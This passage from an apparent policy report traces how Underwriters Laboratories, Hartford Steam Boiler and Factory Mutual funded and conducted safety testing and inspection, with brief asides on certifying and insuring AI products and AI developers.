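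Because UL kept failures private, an insurer or shopper checking its lists could not tell a heater that had failed from one that UL had never tested. This privacy probably made manufacturers more willing to submit doubtful products, since a failure cost them the fee but did not damage their reputation. UL could then point out faults that it might otherwise never have seen. But if the manufacturer sold the product anyway, UL did not warn buyers.

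### Who has controlled UL since 1968

The insurers lost their majority at UL about fifty years after they stopped paying for its tests. At the 1968 annual meeting, UL's president, Baron Whitaker, announced that no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats on the board of trustees. Membership would be open to consumers' representatives, government bodies, public utilities and safety experts as well as insurers. The trustees and members who joined in 1969 included the director of the National Bureau of Standards, the commandant of the Coast Guard and a newspaper columnist who wrote for consumers.

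At about the same time, after surveying consumers and users of industrial equipment, UL raised the number of follow-up inspections at each factory from one a year to four. It also began requiring manufacturers to reimburse it for any losses that resulted when they put its mark on products that didn't meet its standards. This shifted part of the cost of a misused mark from UL to the manufacturer, if the manufacturer could afford to pay.

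Whitaker said one reason for the reorganisation was the interest in consumer safety at the time. Congress had created a National Commission on Product Safety in November 1967, and UL had good reason to think that federal regulation might follow. The commission held 22 days of hearings from 1968 to 1970. *Governing Safety*, a conference paper on those hearings, reports that UL joined trade associations and retailers in defending industry self-regulation. The commissioners doubted that private efforts could prevent enough injuries.

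The commission's chairman, Arnold Elkind, presented its conclusions to senators in June 1970, in a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970). He said that household products were associated with 20 million injuries and 30,000 deaths a year. He listed testing laboratories, trade associations, state laws and lawsuits among the existing methods of reducing these hazards, and called those methods "chronically deficient". He directed much of his criticism at standards that manufacturers agreed on among themselves, because the least responsible companies could hold the others back. That objection applies less directly to UL, whose own engineers wrote its standards.

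Elkind wanted a federal agency with the power to set compulsory standards and to require independent tests of some products. When the committee's chairman asked who would pay for a test, Elkind answered that the manufacturer would. The commission had considered government testing of every consumer product before it went on sale, but rejected the idea as unnecessary and far too expensive. Elkind and the commission thought private testing had failed, but they still planned to rely on private laboratories and manufacturers' money.

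Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission through the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, but the new agency did not displace UL. By the time Cheit wrote, the commission had adopted about a dozen product safety standards since 1973, some of which courts had struck down, while UL had more than 500 in force.

In 2012 UL moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company owned by the non-profit. Ten years later it separated that company, now called UL Solutions, from the bodies that do its research and write its standards. UL Solutions sold shares to the public in April 2024, raising about $950 million at a valuation of about $7 billion. Manufacturers are still its main customers, but the profit on their fees now belongs partly to outside investors. Those investors gain when UL sells more certificates and stand to lose if a scandal makes the certificates worthless,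 although that loss might come years later.

Manufacturers pay UL to certify products that contain AI, as they do for other products. UL also sells a benchmark that measures how fast a computer runs AI models. Developers of AI agents also pay for their own audits under AIUC-1, a newer standard linked to insurance.

### Could manufacturers take their business elsewhere?

A laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees might go easy on them, but a manufacturer can put pressure on a laboratory only if it can use another one. In the 1970s, UL's critics complained that manufacturers had no alternative. Rawie (1980), in *Economics of the Product Certification Industry*, a report for the National Bureau of Standards, describes the dispute. Senator James Abourezk, who led hearings on the subject, told the Senate in 1977 that no manufacturer could sell an electrical appliance nationally without UL's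 seal. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, thought that some certifiers had monopoly power and might be overcharging or keeping good products off the market.

UL denied this and told the senators that it led the market because it gave good service. It added that 17 of the 18 states that had formally interpreted "approved equipment" also accepted electrical certificates from other laboratories.

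If Abourezk was right, UL's market power at least protected it from pressure to be lenient. A manufacturer that needs UL's seal cannot threaten to leave after a failed test. More competition might bring fees down, but it would also let manufacturers look for the laboratory with the easiest tests. Rawie had no figures on how often this happened and listed it among the questions economists still needed to study.

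The Federal Trade Commission's staff also complained that UL had certified aluminium building wiring that might cause fires. UL replied that the staff were relying on unsupported hearsay, that the wire was reasonably safe when electricians installed it properly, and that it had already taken steps to make the wire safer. The commission had proposed a rule to regulate certifiers but never put it into effect. Its staff later told Cheit that UL was usually above reproach.

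UL's history includes an example of a paying client that accepted a failed test result. In the 1960s, UL engineer John Drengenberg was testing radios for Arvin, a supplier to the retailer Sears. One radio cracked open in an impact test, far enough for someone to reach in and touch a live part. He told Arvin, which strengthened the case, and some months later he saw the improved radio in a Sears shop. The anecdote is UL's own, but it shows how a test could make a product safer without an insurer's involvement.

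Insurers could still have kept UL strict by rewarding manufacturers that used it, though the evidence that they did is mixed. Cheit reports that some insurers charged more for product liability cover if a manufacturer used a laboratory other than UL. But Rawie cites a 1979 study that suggested certification made no difference to the price or availability of this cover.

### Cheit's comparison and the woodstove standard

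Cheit carried out the most careful test of the claim that private standards are weak. He looked for hazards for which both a private body and a federal agency had written a standard, found four suitable pairs and conducted 72 interviews. He deliberately chose private organisations with good reputations, so his results show what private standards can achieve at their best and are a poor guide to the average trade association.

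Either the government's standard or the private one could be the stricter. For grain elevators, where dust can explode, the private standard had no serious rules on controlling dust, which the industry disliked having. The federal rule was tougher but took almost ten years. For fire extinguishers on aircraft, the private standard required more than the government's did. Engineers with a professional interest in fire protection had written the private standard, and they tended to favour more protection whatever it cost.

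The comparison involving UL was about woodstoves, which became popular again in the 1970s. UL had been certifying them for more than 25 years under in-house requirements and published a formal standard in 1979. In the main tests, engineers lit very hot fires in the stove and measured the temperature of the walls around it. For the stove to pass, an exposed wall could get no more than 117°F hotter than the surrounding air.

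Many of the standard's numbers were educated guesses. For stoves with glass doors, UL swung a two-inch steel ball at the glass to imitate an accidental jab with a poker. An engineer told Cheit that the force "seemed about right". One engineering society thought the glass test was unreasonably severe, while a few manufacturers thought the standard as a whole was too lax.

The most serious gap in UL's standard was that it had no test for how much creosote a stove produced. Creosote is a tarry substance that wood smoke leaves inside the chimney, where it can later catch fire. Cheit attributes about 60% of woodstove fires to it. The tests also used unusually dry wood and very hot fires, which minimize creosote. Several consultants told Cheit that a manufacturer might pass the heat tests by changing its stove in ways that produced more creosote in people's homes, though nobody knew whether any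 manufacturer had done so.

Officials at the National Bureau of Standards and the National Fire Protection Association objected to this gap. UL answered that continuing research should make a test possible later, but years afterwards it still had no plans for one. A UL engineer told Cheit that UL would develop a test if the stove industry requested it and "would pay for it".

That remark is the best evidence that UL's dependence on fees affected its work. UL left out a test for the largest cause of fires because manufacturers had not asked for it, though it does not seem to have passed stoves that failed the tests it ran. A fire insurer paying for the same research would have had a reason to start with creosote, because it would have paid for many of the burned houses.

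UL had other reasons for not testing stoves for creosote. It said that no suitable test existed, although one independent laboratory was already measuring creosote for clients who wanted advice. UL's engineers considered creosote the owner's problem, because people could burn dry wood and have their chimneys cleaned. Cheit thought that a creosote test might have exposed UL to lawsuits, since it would have amounted to admitting that the stove was partly to blame.

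Competition also made the research less attractive. UL had only 28% of the market for certifying woodstoves, and rival laboratories used its standard without paying to develop it. If UL had spent $100,000 on a creosote test, its rivals could have offered the same test without having to recover that cost.

The government did no better on creosote. The Consumer Product Safety Commission took up woodstoves after a Michigan salesman wrote to complain about their labels. The law gave it 90 days to rule on his request, but it took nearly two years. It eventually required warning labels and installation instructions but did nothing about creosote, the main hazard, partly because its staff wanted to avoid technical questions whose answers they might have to defend in court. The commission took no fees from manufacturers, so fees can't be the whole explanation for UL's decision.

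More manufacturers followed UL's standard than the government's. Independent laboratories certified roughly 10% of new stoves in 1978 and about 80% by late 1980. Compliance with the federal rule reached about 70% on the most generous assumptions and may have been well below half. Local building codes and manufacturers' liability insurers created demand for certified stoves, which may explain much of the difference. UL also improved its warning labels in response to the agency's concerns, and the threat of regulation may have pushed manufacturers to get their stoves certified.

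These figures do not show how many fires the standard prevented. Fire departments rarely recorded the type of stove or its distance from the wall, and the national records did not separate certified stoves from uncertified ones. Almost all the studies attributed most fires to owners' mistakes, usually bad installation or maintenance. A UL spokesman took this as a sign that the standard worked, but it is weak evidence, because a better stove can prevent some of the fires that careless owners would otherwise cause.

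### The air conditioner that UL did not test

A later case raised the question of whether UL had tested the product at all. After a fire killed a nine-year-old boy, his family's lawyers blamed a window air conditioner made by LG and sold under the Goldstar brand. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *UL Self-Certification Program Raises Safety Questions* (2005), LG itself had certified the air conditioner under UL's Total Certification Program, which let approved manufacturers do their own testing and still use UL's certification. UL advertised the program as a way to get products to market sooner.

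LG said the air conditioner met UL's standard. Tests for the family's side found that some of its plastic parts burned too easily to comply. Their lawyer, Roger Braugh, said LG never produced its certification tests and did not assess how easily the parts burned until more than a year after production began. The case ended in November 2004 with a $34 million verdict, and Braugh then sued UL as well.

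UL replied that it supervised the programme and required at least four inspections a year at each site. These inspections can show that a factory is building the same machine every month, but they would reveal a missing fire test only if the inspector asked to see the results. UL acknowledged that at least ten other companies were in the programme but would not name them. The programme covered 209 types of product in 2004.

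The published account comes largely from the family's lawyers, and one fire cannot show that the whole scheme was unsafe. To judge that, outsiders would need to compare fires in products that manufacturers had tested themselves with fires in similar products that UL had tested. They could not do so because UL kept the names of the companies secret.

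## Hartford Steam Boiler: inspection sold together with insurance

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, insured boilers that its own inspectors examined. If an inspector missed a crack and the boiler exploded, the company paid for the damage up to the policy limit. Those losses fell on its shareholders and, since 2009, on its owner, the German reinsurer Munich Re. UL tested products but sold no insurance, so someone else paid the claim when a heater it had approved burned down a house.

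### Exploding boilers

A boiler holds water and steam under pressure and can explode if the metal gives way. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for American actuaries from around 1916, reports that some exploding boilers travelled half a mile or more.

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. Engineers later built boilers for 30 pounds and more, and many buyers did not understand them. Historian Peter Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes operators who put bricks on the safety valve, which is meant to release steam before the pressure becomes dangerous. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Britain recorded 104 explosions in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, and those in the 1860s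 killed 710 people. Better records and the growing number of boilers account for part of the increase.

In the mid-1800s, a boiler exploded about once every four days in the United States. One of Hartford's worst accidents happened in March 1854, when a boiler exploded at the Fales & Gray railway-car works and killed at least 16 workers, as *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital* recounts.

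### Inspection with and without insurance

The British first tried inspection without insurance. In 1855 Manchester manufacturers set up an association to inspect members' boilers, charging £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Its inspectors only gave advice, and the association lost no money if a boiler they had examined blew up. Its committee opposed insurance on grounds of moral hazard, arguing that it would "induce a carelessness" that ought to be punished.

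Only a fraction of Manchester's boiler owners joined the association, partly because many wanted insurance, which it did not offer. From 1859 new companies sold inspection and insurance together, and they took so much business that in 1864 the association began guaranteeing the boilers it inspected. Owners may have trusted an inspector more when his employer had money at risk, or they may simply have wanted compensation if a boiler exploded.

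Hartford's founders had belonged to a local discussion group, the Polytechnic Club, according to Hartford Steam Boiler's *The history of HSB*. They borrowed the idea of selling inspection together with insurance from Britain, and at first charged between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured each year, with a minimum of $30. Fitch gives the example of a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover, which would have paid $40. He called the product "dual protection" because the owner got inspections to prevent an explosion and money if one happened anyway. He thought prevention was worth more to a manufacturer than the money.

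Bartrip reports that British boiler owners often took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get a cheap inspection. But an insurer that could lose only £100 sometimes decided that inspecting wasn't worth the trouble. Selling inspection with insurance worked only if the insurer stood to lose enough to justify the visit.

### What the inspector did

In October 1907 an inspector named T.P. Ware examined two boilers belonging to the city of Fort Worth, Texas, and found nothing wrong. According to the report that Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) sent to the city, he first checked the plates and tubes inside for scale, a mineral crust that builds up from the water and can make the metal overheat. He also looked for corrosion and pitting, checked that the internal braces were sound and tight, examined the seams for signs of strain, and made sure that the openings to the gauges and other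 fittings were clear. He then looked outside for leaks at the seams and tube ends and checked that the fittings worked.

Inspectors also gave some boilers a hydrostatic test, filling them with water and raising the pressure to see whether they held. In November 1889, Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers and gave 640 of them this test, according to the company's journal, *The Locomotive*. They examined only 3,552, or 39%, both inside and out. A boiler has to be shut down before an inspector can climb into it, and the factory loses production while the boiler is cold. A British insurer told Parliament that most of its clients resisted shutting down their boilers, so it had to either end their policies or settle for inspecting the outside.

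Inspecting boilers could be dangerous. In the 1890s an explosion killed Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector, no more than five minutes after he entered the boiler room. According to a report of the accident reprinted in Farm Collector, the boiler was at its usual pressure.

Most of the faults inspectors found were minor. In 1915 they recorded 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Scale stuck to the metal was the most common, with 42,673 cases, but they considered only 1,557 of those dangerous. Defective tubes and flues were dangerous much more often, in 6,683 of 15,156 cases. In 1,489 cases somebody had overloaded the safety valve.

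The inspector listed the necessary repairs in a report to the owner. If the owner refused to make them, the insurer could decline to cover the boiler or end the policy. In November 1889 Hartford's inspectors judged 36 boilers unsafe for further use, about one in 250 of those they visited. More than a century later the company still generally insured only equipment that it had inspected or had the right to inspect, according to Hartford Steam Boiler's *Form 10-K* (1996), its annual report to shareholders and regulators.

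But owners who were refused cover could keep using their boilers. The chairman of a British insurer testified in 1870 that his company could not condemn a dangerous boiler, only decline to renew the policy. He knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Refusing cover spared the insurer a claim but did not make the people working near the boiler any safer.

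### Half the premium

Inspection took about half of all premium income in Fitch's time. His preferred premium formula shows why. It charged $25 per boiler for inspection, sales commission and administration, with an adjustment for districts where inspectors had to travel further. To pay for losses, it added $2 per $1,000 of cover, plus another 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler.

The owner of a plant with three boilers and $30,000 of cover would pay $144, excluding the district adjustment: $75 for inspection and running costs, $60 for the basic loss charge and $9 for the extra charge per boiler. The $75 is slightly more than half of the total. Doubling the cover would double the loss charges but leave the $75 unchanged, because the sum insured doesn't affect how long a boiler takes to inspect.

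Hartford's accounts for the early 1990s show the share of premiums paid out in claims. They combine inspection with commissions and other costs, so they do not show how much the company spent on inspection alone.

| Year | Claims, % of premiums | Expenses, % of premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 43.6 | 49.2 |
| 1992 | 50.3 | 49.2 |
| 1993 | 57.1 | 50.5 |
| 1994 | 42.5 | 50.5 |
| 1995 | 39.8 | 50.9 |

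An insurer can always spend less on inspection, but it gains only if claims rise by less than it saves. Suppose it collects $100, spends $50 on inspection and pays $20 in claims. Cutting inspection by half would save $25, so the insurer would make more money unless claims rose to $45 or more. Fitch warned that any large saving on inspection risked a large proportional rise in losses, though he gave no figures for an insurer that had tried it.

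An insurer might also spend so much on inspection because its customers want to buy it, which Trout calls the "specialization effect". Without a policy, those customers might have hired their own engineers and had just as few explosions. Spending half the premium on inspection is good evidence that inspection was a real part of the product, but not of how many explosions the inspectors prevented.

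A low ratio of claims to premiums is also weak evidence of prevention. Hartford's ratio fell from 57.1% to 39.8% between 1993 and 1995, while its expenses hardly changed. The company credited a campaign to choose its customers more carefully. Claims can also be low in some years by chance, especially in a small market. In Missouri, Hartford's claims were 58.92% of premiums in 2022 and 3.69% in 2023, according to the Missouri Department of Insurance's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*.

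### Did insured boilers explode less often?

Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers. Hartford was well placed to make one, because its journal kept a numbered list of reported explosions around the country, which had reached 161 by the end of November 1889. The entries describe explosions at sawmills, at breweries and on tugboats in gruesome detail, including how far the blast threw the engineer, but they do not sort the boilers by whether they were insured.

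Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that in one month of 1869, only one of the 2,500 boilers in the company's care had suffered damage, and that was slight. Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers in 1870 and had averaged 48 explosions a year over the previous decade, so in a typical year between one in 2,000 and one in 4,000 exploded. At that rate, 2,500 ordinary boilers would have produced about one explosion a year, so a month without one does not show that the company's inspections prevented explosions.

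Hartford's inspectors found dangerous defects less often in November 1889 than in January 1871. In the earlier month they found 163 among 1,030 boilers, or about 16 per 100, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*. In the later month they found about 7 per 100. The drop is consistent with owners making repairs, but these are only two months, and the inspectors may have changed what they counted as dangerous.

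Fitch came closest to a comparison when he wrote that railway locomotives, whose owners mostly did not insure the boilers, had suffered "excessively heavy" accidents and losses. Locomotives also shake their boilers and work them hard, so insurance may have had little to do with it. Explosions fell noticeably after a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, took control of how railways designed, built and inspected these boilers, which is, if anything, evidence for government regulation.

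Any comparison of insured and uninsured boilers would also have to account for selection. Witnesses told Parliament that the British firms that paid for inspection or insurance were the careful ones, which kept their boilers in good order anyway. Suppose careful owners have one explosion a year for every 5,000 boilers and careless owners have one for every 1,000. If only careful owners buy insurance, insured boilers will explode one-fifth as often as uninsured ones, even if inspection prevents no explosions. The difference will be larger still if the insurer turns away bad boilers.

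British deaths from boiler explosions fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 31 a year between 1882 and 1885, although the country was using far more steam power. In 1870, private inspection reached fewer than a fifth of boilers. If those boilers were as dangerous as the rest, preventing every explosion among them would have cut deaths by only about a fifth, so inspection can't explain most of the decline unless it spread very quickly. Bartrip thinks inspection may have contributed, but he also points to stronger steel, machine riveting, better medical care and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries.

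Insurers may have helped even uninsured boiler owners by investigating explosions and publishing their findings. Marten, the chief engineer of a British insurer, republished its records in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* so that anyone who used steam could read them. A comparison of insured and uninsured boilers would not show this benefit, because the owners of both could learn from the same book.

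### From company rules to state law

Hartford Steam Boiler says its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. This is the company's account of its own importance, but it is plausible because Hartford was the only boiler insurer in the United States for its first seventeen years. An owner who wanted cover had good reason to order a boiler that Hartford's inspectors would accept.

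American states began to make such rules compulsory after a series of disasters. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where more than 400 people worked. According to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018), the roof and all four floors collapsed, trapping survivors under timber and machinery as the building burned. Fifty-eight people died. An inspector had examined the inside of the boiler less than three months earlier, found no defects and pronounced it safe.

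After another explosion the following year, Massachusetts passed rules for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then produced a national code despite opposition from manufacturers and railway managers. Its first edition is dated 1914. A national board of inspectors followed. It is hard to say how much of the code came from Hartford's standards, since engineers had been issuing their own guidelines.

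By the 1990s an American business could not legally run many kinds of boiler without a certificate of inspection, and state authorities normally accepted an inspection by the owner's insurer. The inspector had to hold a commission from the national board and the state authorities. One visit could therefore satisfy both the insurer and the law, so the owner did not have to pay for two. Hartford's inspectors also certified new boilers for manufacturers under the ASME codes, and the company did more of this work than anyone else in the world.

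British insurers fought compulsory government inspection. When Parliament received a bill to require it in 1869, directors of one insurer went to London to lobby against the bill, and its sponsors withdrew it without a debate. Trade unions wanted the law to require competence tests for the men who tended boilers, and they accused insurers of opposing the tests because they would reduce insurance sales. An inspector who came a few times a year could not stop a careless operator from weighting down the safety valve between visits.

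### When the inspector also sells the policy

A company that both certifies and insures a boiler has a reason to be lenient. If it refuses a certificate, the owner may have to shut the plant and will be tempted to try another insurer. Hartford had no American rival until 1883, but by around 1916 thirteen companies sold boiler insurance. In 1995 Hartford still had about 40% of the American market, and no other company had more than 10%. Like UL, Hartford could withstand the loss of an angry customer better than a small competitor could.

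The usual reply is that the insurer pays if it is wrong, whereas a state inspector who passes a cracked boiler does not have to pay for the factory, and neither did the original Manchester association. This gives the insurer a reason to inspect carefully, but only in proportion to its share of the loss. Hartford's first policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings, not injuries or deaths. Until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers thought about $5,000 per boiler was the proper average amount of cover. The Brockton explosion killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. An insurer with $5,000 at stake would have paid 2% of the property damage and nothing for the deaths.

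Insurers later raised their limits and began covering the owner's liability for deaths and injuries, which gave them more to lose from a bad inspection. Fitch thought the largest disasters were as hard to predict from past experience as earthquakes, and concluded that the wisest protection was "the best possible inspection service".

Higher limits also led insurers to pass more of the risk to reinsurers. In 1995 Hartford Steam Boiler generally kept no more than $3 million of the loss on any one risk. If its inspector had missed a fault that caused $50 million of insured damage, reinsurers would have paid about $47 million of it. Hartford would probably have paid for some of that later, because reinsurers raise their prices after bad years. It was already paying much more for reinsurance, partly because of its earlier losses.

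## Factory Mutual: factory owners who insured and inspected one another

The Factory Mutual companies, a group of New England fire insurers that began in 1835 and now trades as FM, belonged to the mill owners they insured. These owners kept the savings from preventing fires, whereas Hartford Steam Boiler's savings from preventing explosions went to its shareholders. The mill owners also paid for one another's fires, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their mills.

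### Zachariah Allen's complaint

Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Rhode Island, paid to alter it to reduce the chance of a bad fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium, but the insurer refused, according to FM's *Our history*. Premiums were rising that year for all mill owners, whatever their record of fires, as Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there* explains.

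In 1835 Zachariah Allen and some like-minded factory owners founded the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company. According to the Insurance Hall of Fame's *Zachariah Allen*, it insured only factories with good fire protection and inspected each one every year. Edward Atkinson, president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual from 1878, recalled in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900) that the early mutuals charged about three-quarters of what stock insurers charged for the same property. He writes in detail and with some pride.

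Around 1850 he had asked the head of a prosperous Boston stock company whether it insured cotton mills. The man joked that he would gladly insure them "to burn up", but not against fire at any premium. The great Boston fire of 1872 ruined the stock company.

One mutual could not survive the loss of a whole factory, so Allen formed a second in 1848 and helped start others, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. Owners then divided each mill's insurance among several companies. Even so, the Boston company collected $33,320 in premiums in 1850 and 1851 and insured single properties for up to $30,000, so one total loss could have used up nine-tenths of its cash.

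By 1900 the mutuals insured about $1 billion of property. There were once forty of them, and the last three merged in July 1999, according to the Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation's *Report on Examination* (2024). FM now insures a quarter of the Fortune 500 and employs nearly 2,000 engineers, according to its *Our organization*.

### How one member's fire reached the others

Each member paid a premium at the start of the year. The mutual used the money to cover fire losses and expenses, then returned what was left as a dividend. If the money ran out, the mutual could demand more from its members. In the early years members signed notes promising up to five times their premium, though none of the companies had to call for extra money between 1850 and 1900.

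Suppose twenty equal mills each pay $1,000. Expenses and small fires take $6,000, which leaves $14,000, or a refund of $700 each. If one mill also has a $10,000 fire, only $4,000 is left and the refund drops to $200, so the fire costs every other owner $500. A $30,000 fire would leave the company $16,000 short, and each member would get a bill for $800.

When a $10,000 fire burns one of twenty mills in a mutual, each owner loses $500 of refund, including the owner of the burned mill. The other nineteen therefore bear $9,500 of the loss, and most of the moral hazard remains. The advantage of mutual ownership is that those nineteen want a strict inspector to visit. Their interest in inspection weakens as the company grows. Among 2,000 mills, the same fire would cost each member $5, and few owners would make much effort to prevent that. A large mutual has to rely on its paid inspectors. A mutual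 for AI developers would have very few members, so each would have a strong reason to prevent the others' losses but might be unable to pay its share of them.

Members of the Boston company seem to have behaved well. Atkinson knew of no case in fifty years in which an owner had set a fire for the insurance money. After one settlement, Park Brothers of Pittsburgh found that machinery they had counted as destroyed was in fair condition, and they returned nearly $10,000. Two or three members seemed to claim more than they had lost. The mutuals paid them the correct amount and refused to renew their policies.

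### Inspections and sprinklers

Before 1878, inspections were casual. A company's president or secretary visited about once a year, usually a few weeks before the policy expired, and nobody kept tables showing which kinds of mill lost money. When Atkinson took over the Boston company that year, he cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills he could not bring up to standard. He also arranged quarterly inspections, and the mutuals shared the cost.

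He wanted to know about the people running a mill as well as the building. He and his chief inspector, William Whiting, once separately graded every insured property from one to five. They differed by two points on one property and by one point on fewer than ten. The two men clearly shared a standard, but we cannot tell from their agreement whether the low-graded mills had more fires.

Atkinson's biggest demand was for automatic sprinklers, which open when a fire heats them. Very few manufacturers had fitted them by 1880. Some of his fellow insurers doubted they would work, and two opposed them outright. He told his colleagues that the mutual system would break down without sprinklers, because mills were getting larger and their machines faster. He said they must make sprinklers a condition of insurance. More than half the installation work was complete in ten years and the rest in twenty.

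Members paid for the equipment themselves. Sprinklers cost about three cents per square foot of floor, and pumps, pipes and hydrants cost up to five cents more. The owner of a 100,000-square-foot mill might spend $8,000, about 2.5% of the property's value. Owners had more reason to spend it when the insurer returned the savings to them, an assurance Allen had failed to get from his stock insurer.

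### A laboratory that chose its own questions

By 1900 the mutuals jointly ran a laboratory in a Boston basement, with staff who had no financial interest in the products they examined. Because the insurers were paying, the staff could study hazards that no manufacturer had asked about.

Lubricating oil was an early example, from before the laboratory opened. Atkinson had traced several destructive fires to overheated machine bearings. One oil he had tested lost 24% of its weight or volume to evaporation in ten hours at 140 degrees. After further tests, he could find only one safe, well-made mineral oil on the market. He told the other makers that he would warn every member not to buy from them. When they threatened to sue, he urged them to go ahead, because he wanted the facts published. They changed their methods instead. A year later, he tried to buy some of the dangerous oil for an experiment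 and could not find any. Several members told him they had saved more on oil over the next two years than they had spent on insurance.

The laboratory also tested whether rats could start fires by gnawing matches. The first rat ignored the matches for two weeks before it began gnawing them and set them alight, while the second began gnawing at once.

Such tests would have been hard to fund from manufacturers' fees, as UL's lack of a creosote test suggests. The mutuals could test the fire risk from rats and matches without waiting for the match industry to take an interest.

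The research later became much more elaborate. At a test centre in West Glocester, Rhode Island, engineers could burn full-size racks of stored goods to see which sprinklers controlled the fire, according to FM Approvals, the FM subsidiary that certifies products. By 1974 the research staff included mathematicians, physicists and chemists with doctorates. Their chief operating officer, John Rhodes, summed up their philosophy as "losses can be controlled" in an interview described in the Norwood Historical Society's *Factory Mutual Research Corp Pioneers Advanced Scientific Fire Research and Prevention*.

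### Who pays for an approval today

Manufacturers pay for FM's product approvals. FM Approvals' *The certification process* sets out the steps. A manufacturer applies and receives a list of the required tests and a cost estimate. If it agrees, it sends samples for testing. FM Approvals also checks quality control at the factory when the customer or site is new. A product that passes can carry the "FM Approved" mark and is listed in a public guide. Auditors then keep returning to the factory, as UL's inspectors do.

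FM Approvals acknowledges that approved products may cost more than similar ones. Some buyers are FM policyholders, who may therefore pay for approvals through the price of their sprinklers and roofs. They pay for FM's general research through their premiums, since FM includes research, inspection and engineering advice in its insurance.

The approvals business has also become profitable for the insurer. In 1995 the laboratory belonged to a non-profit corporation that certified products for about 1,900 manufacturers and service companies, according to *Factory Mutual Research Corporation* (1995), a notice from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. FM Approvals is now a company that pays its profits to FM. It paid $98.6 million between 2018 and 2022, with yearly payments ranging from $15 million to $22.9 million.

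FM therefore has some of UL's temptation to keep manufacturers happy. But it would also have to pay if an approved sprinkler failed in a factory it insured. Under its main reinsurance contract at the end of 2022, FM would have paid the first $300 million of a loss at one property, although other contracts could reduce that for particular sites. A single loss of that size would equal about fifteen years of payments from FM Approvals. In 1995, Hartford Steam Boiler generally kept about a hundredth as much of any one risk.

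Unlike Factory Mutual's laboratory, UL has no parent that would pay for a burned factory. A buyer could not learn this from how the two laboratories described their independence. In OSHA's *Underwriters Laboratories Incorporated* (1995), UL described itself as completely independent of the manufacturers whose products it tested, and Factory Mutual's laboratory told OSHA much the same about itself, but both descriptions concern only ownership and control. Because Factory Mutual insures property, though, it has less reason to study products that injure people without destroying buildings.

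FM's customers own it and have a say in how it is run, which may make it less inclined than a stock insurer to reject safe products. Each member has one vote, and every director except the chairman, any vice chairman and the president must represent a policyholder. In 2022 the board included senior executives from Disney and Emerson Electric, whose companies would have to buy whatever FM required.

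### Did protected factories burn less?

The Boston company recorded 1,927 fires and $4.02 million of losses over fifty years, an average loss of 16.5 cents a year for every $100 of insurance. Atkinson gives no matching figure for unprotected mills, so the two can't be compared directly.

His national figures allow a rough comparison. Americans paid about $132 million in fire premiums in 1899, and he thought the insured property was worth more than $20 billion. If insurers paid out 60% of those premiums, as they had in 1882, losses were roughly 40 cents per $100, more than twice the Boston company's rate. But this estimate covers a single year, and most of the property was not factories. Mills full of cotton dust and oil should have been more dangerous than houses, so the mutual's record looks even better.

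Much of the difference must have come from choosing good risks. The mutuals sought well-run mills and dropped poorly run ones. They also stayed out of crowded city districts, where a fire at a careless neighbour's property could spread to a careful owner's. This protected them from accumulation risk when the great fires in Chicago and Boston ruined many stock insurers.

The better evidence that prevention reduced losses comes from property that the mutuals continued to insure and improved. Paper mills had far more than their share of losses, partly because of the long hollow roofs over their machines. The mutuals raised premiums and pressed the owners to rebuild, and in 1887 they set up a separate company so that paper makers could serve as its directors. Atkinson reported in 1900 that his company had not lost more than $5,000 on any paper mill in ten years. The total damage from a fire may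 have been larger, since several mutuals usually shared the insurance on each mill, and a small group of mills could also avoid large losses for a decade by chance.

Picker rooms, where machines opened and cleaned raw cotton or wool, are a more persuasive case. The early mutuals thought them too dangerous to insure. Owners then gave them much more protection than the rest of the mill, and they came to lose less than the main buildings in proportion to their value. Careful ownership can't easily explain the difference, because the same person owned the picker room and the mill beside it. Atkinson did not publish the calculation behind this comparison.

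He also estimated how much sprinklers would save. None of his company's four largest losses began in a place with automatic sprinklers, and he was sure that sprinklers would have prevented all four. Counting other fires that sprinklers would probably have controlled, he expected future losses of 10 cents per $100 or less, about 40% below the fifty-year average. He had made sprinklers compulsory himself, so he may not have been impartial.

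### The mills that the mutuals refused

The mutuals dropped one large, old-style mill, with buildings eight or nine storeys high, as soon as they could. Like the boilers that insurers rejected, the mill remained dangerous, and its worst building burned down soon afterwards.

Atkinson does not say what happened to the other owners whose policies he cancelled in 1878 and 1879. They could repair their mills and apply again, go without insurance, or try a stock company. Atkinson thought stock insurers had too often been "betting that bad risks will not burn", though he praised their recent work on prevention, especially in Boston. By 1916 many stock insurers were using the rating schedules that Riegel described, so an owner outside the mutuals could get the kind of discount that Allen's insurer had refused.

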